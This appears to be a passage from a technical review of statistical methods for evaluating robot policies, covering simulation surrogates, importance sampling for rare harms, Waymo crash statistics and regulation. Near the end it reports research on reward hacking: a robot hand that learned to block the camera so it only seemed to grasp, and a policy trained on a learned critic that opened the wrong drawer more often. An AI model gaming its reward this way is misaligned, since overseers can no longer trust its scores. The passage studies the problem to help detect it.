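Sim2Val estimates the best coefficient from the same pairs it uses for the final estimate. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces a bias, which they call very small, and suggest using separate data where the bias matters. Badithela and colleagues argue that reusing the pairs can make the confidence intervals too narrow. Their own method guarantees coverage, which is how often an interval contains the true value in repeated experiments, for any sample size, while Sim2Val does not.

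To test this, Badithela and colleagues generated artificial data with a known average and 100 pairs per experiment. As they added up to 10,000 simulated results, Sim2Val's coverage fell below the stated level in the settings where its intervals were narrower than SureSim's.

The size of the effect is surprising because these intervals used Chebyshev's inequality, which usually makes intervals much wider than necessary. At 90% confidence, it gives a margin of 3.2 standard errors, compared with 1.6 for the normal approximation. A low estimate of the standard error could explain the effect by itself only if the estimate were about half the true value, which is unlikely with 100 pairs. Some feature of the artificial data or the code may have contributed.

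*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence for the underlying concern. It studies PPI++, a tuned version of prediction-powered inference that estimates its coefficient in essentially the same way. When applied to the pairs used for tuning, the standard formula for the variance of PPI++ always gives a smaller number than the formula for the physical average alone, so the interval looks narrower even if the surrogate's scores are pure noise. On protein data with a correlation of 0.81 and 20 labelled examples, the intervals contained the true average only 87% of the time, less often than ordinary intervals did.

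Tuning can also make the estimate itself less precise. For data that follow a bell curve, Mani and colleagues prove that a tuned coefficient beats the physical average only if the correlation exceeds

1/√(n − 2)

This is 0.24 for 20 pairs and 0.13 for 60. It is 0.071 for the quadruped's 200 pairs, where the observed correlation was 0.073, so it is unclear whether the untrained simulator helped.

The usual remedy is cross-fitting. The evaluator splits the pairs in half, estimates the coefficient from the first half and applies it to the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. This removes the bias, and in Mani and colleagues' experiments it restored coverage to the level of ordinary intervals. But each coefficient comes from half as many pairs, so the correlation needed for an improvement rises to 0.35 with 20 pairs and 0.19 with 60.

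An evaluator with a few dozen pairs therefore has good reason to fix the coefficient in advance, at one or at a value from earlier experiments, and to use an interval with a finite-sample guarantee. With hundreds of pairs and a high correlation, as in the driving tests, estimating the coefficient adds little error. Chebyshev's inequality is a poor choice for very high confidence, because its margin grows to 10 standard errors at 99%.

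### When exact pairs are unavailable

Copying a physical scene into a simulator requires knowing where each object is. Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) show in *X4Val* that simulation can help without such copies. They wanted to estimate how often a Franka arm could stack one block on another, but had no tracking system to measure the blocks' positions. They trained a small network to predict success from the first camera image, initially on 5,000 simulated rollouts of a different policy and then on 100 physical rollouts. The network works because some arrangements, such as blocks that lie far apart, are hard both in simulation and on the physical robot.

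The network's prediction serves as the surrogate. For the extra scenes, the team arranged the blocks on the real table 200 times and photographed them without running the robot. They used a form of cross-fitting in which every physical rollout contributes to the estimate, but the prediction for each rollout comes from a network trained without it. The combined estimate had lower variance than the average of the physical rollouts alone, whether they split the rollouts into two groups or ten.

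X4Val can also use data from earlier policies. In a driving test, Luo and colleagues had 200 results for the newest of six policy versions and 1,000 for each of the other five. The older results improved the predictions, and the variance fell by 38.4%. But the "real" outcomes in this test came from a detailed simulator, so the test does not measure how much the variance would fall on real roads.

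Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, point out that X4Val still needs a prediction for every physical trial and that its guarantee holds only for large samples. Their method needs no predictions for individual scenes. It tests every possible value of the true average with a series of bets like N-SCORE's. After each physical outcome y, the program multiplies the evidence against a candidate value m by

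1 + λ(y − m)

where λ is the size and direction of the bet. The values that the evidence hasn't ruled out form the interval.

A collection of simulators determines the bets. Each supplies an average and a variance, and the program gives more weight to the simulators that have best predicted the physical outcomes so far. Bad simulators lead to bad bets and a wide interval, but the interval remains valid, even if the evaluator chooses to stop at any time. An earlier paper, *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026), used betting to produce a single estimate without an interval.

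Chen and Weng report intervals about 52% narrower than those of the methods they compared, or 10% narrower with ten trials or fewer. The larger figure is an average over nine methods, some known to be very conservative, so the gain over the best alternative is smaller. The simulators here bring the interval closer to the one an evaluator could compute if they knew the true average and variance from the start. Unlike a control variate, they don't indicate whether the physical scenes happened to be easy, so they can't remove the noise that paired differences remove.

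### Estimating a new policy from old recordings

Off-policy evaluation goes further and tries to estimate a new policy's performance before the robot has run it, using recordings of an older policy. The main method, importance weighting, uses the same kind of weights as the correction for active testing. A recording counts more if the new policy would have been more likely to act that way. Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, give the weight of a recording as

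w = Πₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that a policy takes action aₜ in situation sₜ, and Π multiplies the ratios over all the steps.

Suppose an old policy grasps objects from above 80% of the time and from the side 20% of the time, while a new policy does the reverse. Grasps from above succeed 90% of the time and grasps from the side 50%, so the new policy's true success rate is 58%. In 100 recordings of the old policy, we would expect 72 successes in 80 grasps from above and 10 in 20 from the side. We weight each success by how often the new policy uses that grasp relative to the old one, which is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for grasps from above and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for grasps from the side. The estimate is then (0.25 × 72 + 4 × 10)/100 = 58%.

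The estimate is right on average, but it depends mostly on 20 recordings. The problem gets much worse over many steps. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each recorded action, a recording's weight after 100 steps is nearly 14,000, and a few recordings can determine the estimate. Many robot policies also don't output the probability of each action, which is why Luo and colleagues treat the robot's software as a black box.

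The alternative is to train a model that predicts the outcome of each action. Its estimate varies less, but any error in the model carries over. A doubly robust estimator combines the two by starting from the model's prediction and adding the weighted errors that the model made on the recordings. For a single decision, it is

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [m(xᵢ) + wᵢ(yᵢ − q(xᵢ, aᵢ))]

Here q is the model's predicted success rate for the recorded action, and m is its average prediction over the actions the new policy would choose.

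In the example, suppose the model wrongly predicts success rates of 85% for grasps from above and 60% for grasps from the side. Its estimate for the new policy is then 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 60 = 65%. On the recordings, it predicts 68 successes from above, when there were actually 72, and 12 from the side, when there were actually 10. The weighted correction is (0.25 × 4 − 4 × 2)/100, or −7 points, which lowers the estimate to the correct 58%. If the model had been right and the weights wrong, the errors would have averaged zero, leaving the estimate at 58%. The method is called doubly robust because only the model or the weights have to be right, not both.

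Mani and colleagues note that prediction-powered inference is a special case of this estimator. The simulator serves as the model. The evaluator chooses at random which scenes to run physically, and so knows the weights exactly. One of the two conditions therefore always holds, so a bad simulator doesn't bias the result.

Mandyam and colleagues combine the two methods more directly. They train a model to generate artificial recordings of the new policy, then correct the average from these recordings with weighted real ones. In tests on simulated robot control, stock management and medical treatment, and on real hospital records, their intervals contained the true values at the stated rate and were at least as narrow as intervals from real recordings alone. The method still depends on the old recordings covering what the new policy does, so it suits small changes to a policy better than a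 new design.

### Running a combined evaluation

The evaluator should make the main choices before any of the physical trials that will count:

1. Define the range of scenes, draw n + k of them at random, and randomly select n for physical trials. Xu and colleagues have their testing platform do this, so that laboratories can't choose scenes that favour their own policies.
2. Estimate the correlation across trials from earlier pairs or a small pilot, and use the variance formula to decide whether the saving justifies building the surrogate.
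3. Freeze the surrogate, and fix the coefficient or plan to use cross-fitting.
4. Run the surrogate in all the scenes, several times in each if it is cheap, and average the results for each scene.
5. Run the robot in the selected scenes without replacing any that turn out to be difficult.
6. Report the physical average next to the combined estimate, with n, k, the correlation and the method used for the interval.

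Choosing the narrower of two intervals after seeing both can raise the chance of missing the true value above the allowed error. Badithela and colleagues avoid this in a variant of SureSim by dividing the allowed error between the intervals in advance. For 90% confidence, the variant assigns 7.5 of the 10 percentage points of error to the combined interval and 2.5 to the physical-only one.

Unrepresentative scenes are the most serious threat. If the extra simulated scenes are 10 points easier than the real range and the coefficient is one, the estimate will be 10 points too high, however many simulations the evaluator adds. Driving data carry this risk because test teams often collect more of the interesting or dangerous situations than ordinary traffic contains, as Luo and colleagues note in *Sim2Val*. To check for this, the evaluator can compare the surrogate's average in the paired scenes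 with its average in the extra scenes. If the gap is larger than chance would explain, the two sets differ.

A correction measured on one policy may be wrong for the next, as with a classifier's error rates. Paired results from earlier policies can still help train a surrogate, as in X4Val, but the final correction needs physical trials of the policy under test. The simulated policy doesn't have to be identical to the real one. An evaluator could briefly retrain it for the simulator, as PolaRiS does, provided the same retrained version runs in both the paired and the extra scenes.

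Unmatched random seeds do less harm because they leave the estimate right on average, but they lower the correlation between simulated and real results, so the evaluator saves fewer trials. A diffusion policy starts each movement from random noise, and with different noise it may grasp a cup by the rim in the simulator and by the handle on the robot. Using the same seed gives it the same noise in both, though its movements can still diverge once the real and simulated images differ. When the evaluator can't control the seed on the robot, averaging several simulated runs per scene recovers some of the lost correlation.

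## Estimating how often a robot does harm

Suppose a household robot injures someone or breaks something valuable once in 10,000 tasks. An owner who gives it 30 tasks a day would see this happen about once a year, but 300 laboratory trials would have a 97% chance of producing no harm. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without harm. At five minutes each, that is 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work with one robot.

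Harm is also hard to test for because, although an evaluator can add clutter to make a success test harder, they can't put a child's hand in the arm's path to see what the policy does. Harm can occur even in trials that count as successes, as with the collisions that reward models overlooked. The evaluator should therefore record harm separately from success and grade it by severity, so that a spilled glass of water doesn't count the same as a cut finger.

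### The driving calculation and its sequel

Developers of driverless cars faced this problem first. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to prove themselves. They used the American rates for 2013, which were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. For a test without failures, the calculation is the same as for harmless robot trials, with miles in place of trials. They also calculated the distance needed when some failures do occur:

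| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, no failures seen | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the smallest distance for deaths and more than 500 years to cover the largest. To measure any robot's failure rate to within 20%, as in the second row, the tester has to see about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 failures, however rare they are. A safer car has to drive farther to produce that many failures.

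Ten years later, one company has driven far enough to answer part of the question. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and in 0.01 crashes with serious injury or death, compared with 0.21. Waymo's percentages and totals imply about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo could have had three by chance even if the true average for that distance were nearly nine, but nine would still be 85% fewer than 58.

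Deaths are still too rare to measure. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, so even a record of no deaths would barely count as evidence of an improvement. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to compare deaths separately. Showing a 20% improvement in the death rate would take about 42 times its present mileage.

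The choice of human benchmark affects all these comparisons. In Waymo's figures, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive and adds an estimate of the injury crashes not reported to the police.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, independently found a smaller but still large difference. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with a human rate of 4.06, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate for all such crashes and 81% lower for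 those with injuries. In San Francisco it was only 35% lower, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, it was 4% higher. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

Household robots have no benchmark comparable to the crash rate of human drivers. Police count crashes and governments estimate miles driven, but nobody knows how often people cut their fingers while cooking.

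Some safety engineers object that Kalra and Paddock treat the car as if nothing were known about it before the first mile. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for system-safety specialists, argues that developers take many precautions first, and that the useful question is how much safe driving adds to the confidence they already have. Suppose a robot either has a flaw that causes harm once in 1,000 tasks or is almost perfectly safe. After 1,000 harmless trials, an engineer who was 90% sure the robot was safe should be 96% sure, and one who was 50% sure should be 73% sure. Both should become more confident, but their conclusions still depend heavily on their initial beliefs, as the post concedes.

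### Searching for a failure

Simulation removes the danger and much of the cost, so a program can search for harm on purpose. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, gives the program control over the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise or the movements of a person. It looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in harm. In other words, it maximises

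Σₜ log p(xₜ)

over the sequences that end in harm, where p(xₜ) is the probability of the disturbance at step t. The program usually learns by reinforcement, with a reward for getting closer to a failure. Favouring likely disturbances matters because nobody learns much from a simulated person who leaps in front of the arm. A person who reaches for a cup just as the arm turns is a much more useful discovery.

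The search gives engineers a scenario to study and fix, but it doesn't estimate how often the robot does harm. If it finds harm in 40 of 100 attempts, the 40% measures how good the program is at searching. The probability of the sequence it found can also be far lower than the rate of harm, because many other sequences may lead to harm. If a million different sequences do, each with a probability of 1 in 10 billion, the robot does harm in 1 of every 10,000 tasks on average, which is a million times the probability of any one sequence. The search can also miss harmful sequences, so finding none doesn't show that the robot is safe.

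Predictive red teaming looks for weaknesses in a robot's policy without a physics simulator. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) start with ordinary camera images of the robot's workspace and use an image-editing model to change one thing, such as the colour of the light or whether a person is standing near the table. The model makes four versions of each image, and a vision-language model picks the best or rejects them all. They then pass each selected image through the policy's neural network and measure how far the network's internal representation of it is from those of familiar images.

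If the distance exceeds a threshold, the program flags the image as an anomaly. Majumdar and colleagues set the threshold so that the share of ordinary images it flags equals the policy's known failure rate, which was about 35%. The predicted success rate under each change is then

R = 1 − α

where α is the share of edited images that the program flags.

The team tested the predictions on two policies that grasp objects, with more than 500 physical trials under 12 conditions. For the first policy, the predicted and real success rates differed by 10 percentage points on average, about what chance would produce with some 20 trials per condition. For the second, they differed by 19 points. The rank correlations between predicted and real success rates across conditions were 0.8 for the first policy and 0.7 for the second. The method correctly predicted that changing the height of the table would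 reduce success far more than having a person stand nearby. Changing the height lowered the real success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while the person's presence hardly affected it.

After about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predicted performance, success rates there rose to between two and seven times their earlier levels. This is a good result for a method that needs no trials under the new conditions. But the method can't detect a change that the camera doesn't show, such as a heavier object, and it predicts failure at the task rather than harm. With a person beside the table, a robot may grasp just as reliably but swing its elbow within a centimetre of their face.

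### Estimating the rate by importance sampling

To estimate how often a robot does harm, the evaluator has to know how much more often dangerous scenes occur in the test than in ordinary use. Importance sampling runs dangerous scenes more often than they normally occur and corrects for this with the same weights as in active testing. A scene that is 500 times as common in the test as in ordinary use counts for one five-hundredth as much. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) uses this method to test automated vehicles faster.

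Suppose one scene in 1,000 is hazardous, for example because somebody's hand is in the workspace, and the robot does harm in 10% of hazardous scenes and in no others. The true rate of harm is 1 in 10,000. The evaluator makes half of the 1,000 simulated runs hazardous, so about 50 of them end in harm. Each of these gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and the estimate is

50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001

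or 1 in 10,000. With plain sampling, the evaluator would need 500,000 runs to see 50 harms. The two estimates are about equally precise, with a 95% margin of roughly 27% either way.

Plain sampling needs many more runs when the evaluator wants more precision. A standard error equal to a fraction ε of the true rate p takes about (1 − p)/(pε²) runs. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) gives the example of an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, for which reaching a 1% error takes 10 million runs.

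Importance sampling depends on the evaluator's list of hazards. The 500-fold saving in the example assumes that ordinary scenes, which aren't on the list, are harmless, and 1,000 runs are too few to check this. About 500 of them are ordinary, and by the rule of three, 500 harmless runs are compatible with a harm rate in ordinary scenes of up to 0.6%, 60 times the estimate. If just one ordinary run ended in harm, its weight would be 0.999/0.5, or about 2, and the estimate would jump from 1 to 21 in 10,000. The plain test would have included about 499,500 ordinary scenes, so it would probably have revealed the problem.

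The ideal test would contain only scenes that end in harm, in the same proportions as in ordinary use. Every run would then have the same weight, equal to the rate of harm, so a single run would be enough to find the rate. This test can't be built in practice, because nobody knows in advance exactly which scenes end in harm. Adaptive methods approximate it by running a batch of simulations, shifting the sampling towards scenes that came close to harm, and repeating.

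Importance sampling is harder for robots because each run consists of many steps. If the program changes the probability of every disturbance, the weights multiply, and a few runs can dominate the estimate, as with old recordings in off-policy evaluation. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) makes the sampling depend on the current situation, so the program can change the probabilities only when it makes a difference. On four simulated systems, this method's estimates were more accurate than those of plain sampling and earlier importance-sampling methods.

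The training objective, the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, heavily penalises a program for neglecting a kind of failure that occurs. This penalty matters because a program trained only to cause failures tends to repeat the first method that works. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) points out that estimating a rate efficiently often requires sampling several separate kinds of failure. Suppose half of a robot's harms come from its gripper and half from its elbow, and the program samples only the gripper harms. The estimate will be half the true rate, and its confidence interval will be misleadingly narrow because every run that ended in harm had a similar weight.

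### Traffic that misbehaves at the right moment

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied importance sampling to traffic with many vehicles. They began with records of natural driving, which show how often people brake, change lanes or cut in. They then trained the simulated cars around the vehicle under test to make dangerous moves when these were most likely to lead to a crash.

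Most moments on the road are uneventful, so a network that trains on all of them learns very slowly which moves matter. Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for testing automated vehicles, describes the solution as removing the long stretches when everyone behaves as expected. The network then trains only on the dangerous moments, such as when another driver runs a red light.

The weights correct for the trained car driving more dangerously than humans do. If human drivers would cut in at a certain moment with probability 1 in 1,000, and the trained car does so with probability 1 in 10, a crash that follows counts as one hundredth of a crash. Feng and colleagues report that this makes testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster without biasing the estimate. They also tested a real automated vehicle on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to surround it with simulated traffic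 so that it could react to reckless drivers without any risk of hitting them.

The estimate is unbiased only relative to the traffic model, so the weights would be wrong in a new city where people cut in twice as often as the model predicts. To use the same method for a kitchen robot, the developer would need records of how often people reach across its workspace, how fast they move and whether they pull back when the arm approaches. These records would be harder to collect than traffic data because they come from inside people's homes.

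### Extrapolating from near misses

Evaluators can also count near misses, which happen much more often than harm. The most common measure is time to collision, the gap between two objects divided by the speed at which it is closing. If a gripper is 30 cm from a person's hand and approaching at 50 cm per second, the time to collision is 0.6 seconds. The evaluator records the lowest value in each run.

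The average of these values is of little use for safety, because a policy that is usually cautious but occasionally lunges can have a better average than one that always passes at a moderate distance. Luo and colleagues list minimum time to collision among the measures their paired method could estimate, but they note that measuring the extremes is a separate and critical task.

Extreme-value theory uses only the closest calls. It rests on a mathematical result that, for most kinds of data, the values beyond a high enough threshold follow approximately the same family of curves. If a share ζ of runs crosses the threshold, the probability of going at least a distance y beyond it is

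P = ζ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets how quickly the curve falls. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes ζe^(−y/σ).

Suppose the gripper comes within 5 cm of a hand in 200 of 10,000 simulated runs but never touches it, so ζ is 2%. Contact means going 5 cm beyond the threshold. If σ is 1 cm and ξ is zero, the estimated probability of contact is 1.3 in 10,000. It falls to 0.2 in 10,000 if ξ is −0.1 and rises to 3.5 in 10,000 if ξ is 0.1. The last two estimates differ by a factor of 18, yet 200 close calls can only determine ξ to within about 0.14 either way. The method can give a rough estimate of the probability of harm from a test in which no harm occurred, but the estimate may easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

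Estimating the collision rate from near misses also assumes that a collision differs from a near miss only in distance. This assumption fails if the robot slows down near people it detects, because the near misses then involve people it detected and the collisions involve people it didn't.

The evidence from driving is mixed. The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study filmed American drivers for about a year in the early 2000s and recorded 761 near-crashes and 69 crashes. Later analysis found that the frequencies of the two were strongly related. Most of the crashes were minor, so the study is better evidence that near-crashes predict crashes than that they predict injuries.

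Waymo's figures can be used to check the next step, from minor injuries to serious ones. In the human benchmark, about 5.7% of injury crashes involve a serious injury or death. Applying that share to Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes predicts about ten serious ones, but there were about three. If the human share applied, the chance of three or fewer would be under 1%. The count of three may be slightly low, because Waymo doesn't count a crash as serious until it has the police report. But the benchmark adjusts for unreported injury crashes and not for unreported serious ones, which lowers the human share. Without that adjustment, the gap would be wider.

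The likely reason is that driverless cars have different kinds of crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, compared with about 17% in the human benchmark. According to Smart Cities Dive's report on the IIHS study, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Using one kind of driver's ratio of minor to serious events to estimate the other's danger would have exaggerated that danger by a factor of more than three. For a robot, the estimate could instead be too low, for example if a new policy bumps into people less often but moves faster when it does. Near misses are most useful for comparing versions of the same policy, and a developer should recheck the ratio after any large change.

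### Errors that more simulation can't remove

All these rates describe harm in the simulator. In the worked example, the simulator's 10% harm rate in hazardous scenes depends on how it models contact and how its simulated people react. If the real figure is 30%, the true rate is 3 in 10,000, far outside the confidence interval. Running a million more simulations would narrow the interval without correcting this error. The frequency of hazardous scenes matters just as much, but it is easier to check, because a camera can count how often hands enter a workspace even when no robot is there.

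Paired trials can reveal only large errors in the simulator. If the robot runs physically in n randomly chosen scenes and does no harm, the rate of harm that the simulator misses could still be as high as about 3/n. With 300 pairs, that is 1%, or 100 times the simulated estimate.

The control-variate method doesn't help either. With a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, the 300 pairs will almost always contain no harm in either the simulator or the physical trials. The measured difference is then zero, so the corrected estimate is the same as the simulator's. The usual formula would also give the correction a standard error of zero, although 300 trials without harm don't prove the simulator right.

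The physical trials are more useful in scenes where harm is most likely. The evaluator can replace the person's hand with a padded dummy that measures force, as the Google DeepMind team used props to recreate Veo's dangerous scenes. If the robot runs in 300 hazardous scenes and never does harm that the simulator failed to predict, the rate of missed harm in such scenes is below 1% with 95% confidence. Since only one scene in 1,000 is hazardous, missed harm in these scenes adds at most 1 in 100,000 to the overall rate. The same 300 trials in random scenes could only have shown that missed harm adds less than 1 in 100.

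This argument covers only the hazards that somebody thought of. Estimating harm from the rest requires many hours of ordinary use, which most developers can get only by letting customers or staff use the robot under supervision. Waymo's crash rates on public roads are evidence of this kind. The company uses other tests to justify releasing each version of its software, then uses the crash rates to check whether those tests were right.

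### Safe answers and safe movements

Some robots use a language model to interpret requests and plan tasks. Developers can test the model by giving it thousands of written requests or photographs and checking whether it refuses dangerous requests. They can also check its plans for dangerous steps, such as putting a metal bowl in a microwave. Neither test needs a robot or a simulator, so evaluators can run far more of them than physical trials.

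But a model's refusal in words may not match what the robot does. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots that use foundation models, therefore argues that evaluators have to follow an instruction through the plan and the movements to the final state of the room.

Refusal tests may also cover only a small share of the harm a robot does. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the model refuses 95% of those, and the robot does harm in 20% of the rest. Dangerous requests then lead to harm once in every 100,000 requests. If the robot also does harm in one of every 10,000 harmless requests, by dropping a glass or catching somebody's sleeve, about 91% of the harm comes from requests the model was right to accept. Raising the refusal rate from 95% to 100% would improve the score on a refusal benchmark but prevent only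 9% of the harm.

The evaluator can still use the two kinds of test together, with written tests to estimate the refusal rate and simulation or props to estimate the chance of harm once the robot starts to move. They have to estimate that chance of harm from requests the model accepted, since these may be unusually ambiguous.

### What regulators and standards bodies accept

The European Union's 2022 regulation for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, demonstrating on the road that a vehicle meets this limit would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for 100 cars driving continuously. The regulation therefore lets manufacturers use simulation as part of their evidence, provided they show that it is credible for the purpose.

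To use a simulation for approval, a manufacturer has to document who built it, how they control changes to it, where its data come from, and which situations it covers. The manufacturer also has to check the software for errors, compare the simulation's results with physical tests, and estimate the remaining uncertainty. Approval still requires physical tests on tracks and public roads. These requirements fit the problems described above fairly well, except that agreement with physical tests is very hard to show for rare injuries, though it is easy to show for braking distances.

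The United States relies more on monitoring after release. Companies must report crashes involving automated vehicles to the federal road-safety agency, but they don't have to report mileage, and IIHS argues that the system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. A regulator needs both numbers to calculate the rate of harm. For household robots, developers would have to report hours of use or tasks attempted, as well as any harm.

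The US Food and Drug Administration published guidance in 2023 on simulation evidence for surgical robots and other medical devices. The agency asks for more evidence of a model's credibility when a decision depends heavily on the model and when a wrong decision could hurt patients. The same principle makes sense for robots in general. A simulator used only to suggest which scenes to test physically needs less checking than one used for the final estimate of harm.

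Standards for industrial robots mostly limit how severe harm can be, rather than estimating how often it occurs. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, sets a maximum force for each part of the body, such as 140 newtons when the robot traps a hand and 65 newtons for the face. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main ISO standard for industrial robots, includes this material. A tester can measure the force with an instrument in an afternoon, without knowing how often contact will happen. But a force limit offers little protection when the robot is holding a knife or a pan of hot oil, both common in kitchens.

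## What happens when policies are chosen or trained on the surrogate

Developers often use a surrogate's scores to choose which version of a policy to keep, or as the reward in further training. Both uses favour policies that the surrogate scores too highly. A surrogate that was accurate on the policies used to validate it can therefore be very inaccurate on the policies that result.

### Picking the best of many checkpoints

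Training a policy produces a series of checkpoints, copies of the network that the developer saves along the way. Suppose there are 20 checkpoints, and all of them truly succeed 60% of the time. The surrogate is right on average, but its estimate for each checkpoint has an independent error with a standard deviation of 8 points. The largest of 20 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking checkpoint scores about

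60 + 1.87 × 8 = 75%

On the robot, the winning checkpoint would still succeed 60% of the time. With 100 checkpoints, the winner would score about 80%. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this bias. EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes the paper's example of three equally good options, where the best-looking one appears 0.85 standard deviations too good.

More simulated rollouts would reduce the part of this error that comes from chance, but not the part that comes from a simulator flaw favouring one checkpoint.

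Selection is still worthwhile when the checkpoints differ in true performance. Suppose their true rates have a standard deviation of 6 points around 60%. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(6² + 8²) = 10 points, and the winner scores about 79%. Only 36% of its lead over the average is real, so its true rate is about 67%. The developer gains 7 points over a typical checkpoint, but the winner's score is 12 points higher than its true rate.

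The truly best checkpoint would succeed about 71% of the time, so the developer also loses 4 to 5 percentage points by not finding it. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, call this loss regret and show that choosing the best option and predicting its performance need different methods. In their simulations of business experiments, picking the option with the highest score kept regret lowest. When the options were similar, estimates from data not used to make the choice better predicted how the winner would do.

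The developer can avoid this bias by running new physical trials of the winning policy and reporting only those. A hundred trials give an unbiased estimate of its success rate, to within about 10 percentage points. If the developer instead runs 50 physical trials on each of three finalists and keeps the best, selection biases the estimate again. When all three finalists have a true success rate of 60%, the winner's measured rate would be about 6 points too high on average, so the winner needs another batch of trials.

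*RACE* gives an idea of how far a cheap score can narrow the field. Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, rank checkpoints without running them at all. They take recordings of successful attempts and compare the movement a checkpoint would make at each moment with the recorded one. A deviation costs nothing if it is no larger than the usual differences between recordings of similar situations. Larger deviations lower the score pₜ for that moment, and the program multiplies the scores as it goes:

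Cₜ = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ

The checkpoint's score for the recording is the average of Cₜ over time. A single mistake with a score of 0.5 lowers the average to about 0.55 if it happens at step 10 of 100, but only to about 0.95 if it happens at step 90. Early mistakes lower the score more because, after one, the robot would probably no longer be in the situations that the rest of the recording shows.

Kim and colleagues tested this on eight simulated tasks, with ten training runs per task and 12 checkpoints per run. RACE's top-ranked checkpoint was the best one in 44% of runs, and its top five included the best one in 95%. Ranking by the average squared error of the movements, a common criterion, put the best checkpoint in the top five in only 20% of runs, less than the 42% expected from picking five at random. A developer could therefore use RACE to cut 12 candidates to five for physical trials,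 but it isn't reliable enough to use for the final choice.

Published results don't always correct for selection. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) screened 181 checkpoints in stages, which took 7,980 test runs instead of 72,400. It then picked the winner from six finalists using 400 runs each, and states that its confidence intervals do not correct for this choice. The resulting bias is probably small, about 3 percentage points at most if all six finalists had a true success rate of 60%.

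### Training a policy on a learned score

In reinforcement learning, a policy attempts a task many times, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. This selects for high scores much more strongly than choosing among 20 checkpoints does, because the policy can develop new behaviour that exploits the scorer's mistakes.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an early experiment in which people watched a screen and judged whether a robot hand was holding an object. The policy learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be grasping it. Later work on language models and image generators found that training too hard on a learned reward eventually makes the true results worse.

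Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a case in robotics that is harder to notice, because the true success rate also rises. The task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They trained a policy in simulation for 5,040 attempts, using Robometer's estimate of the probability of success as the reward. They then counted successes and wrong-drawer failures, in which the robot opened the upper drawer further and failed at the task. As a control, they trained other copies on the simulator's own measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. Finally, they ran the policies on a Franka arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table:

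| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, robot | Wrong drawer, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's measurement | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

On the robot, training with Robometer nearly tripled the wrong-drawer failures. The gap between the two rewards was 14 points (95% interval about 4 to 25). Success also improved, so a developer who tracked only success would have shipped a policy that opens the wrong drawer more often than the right one.

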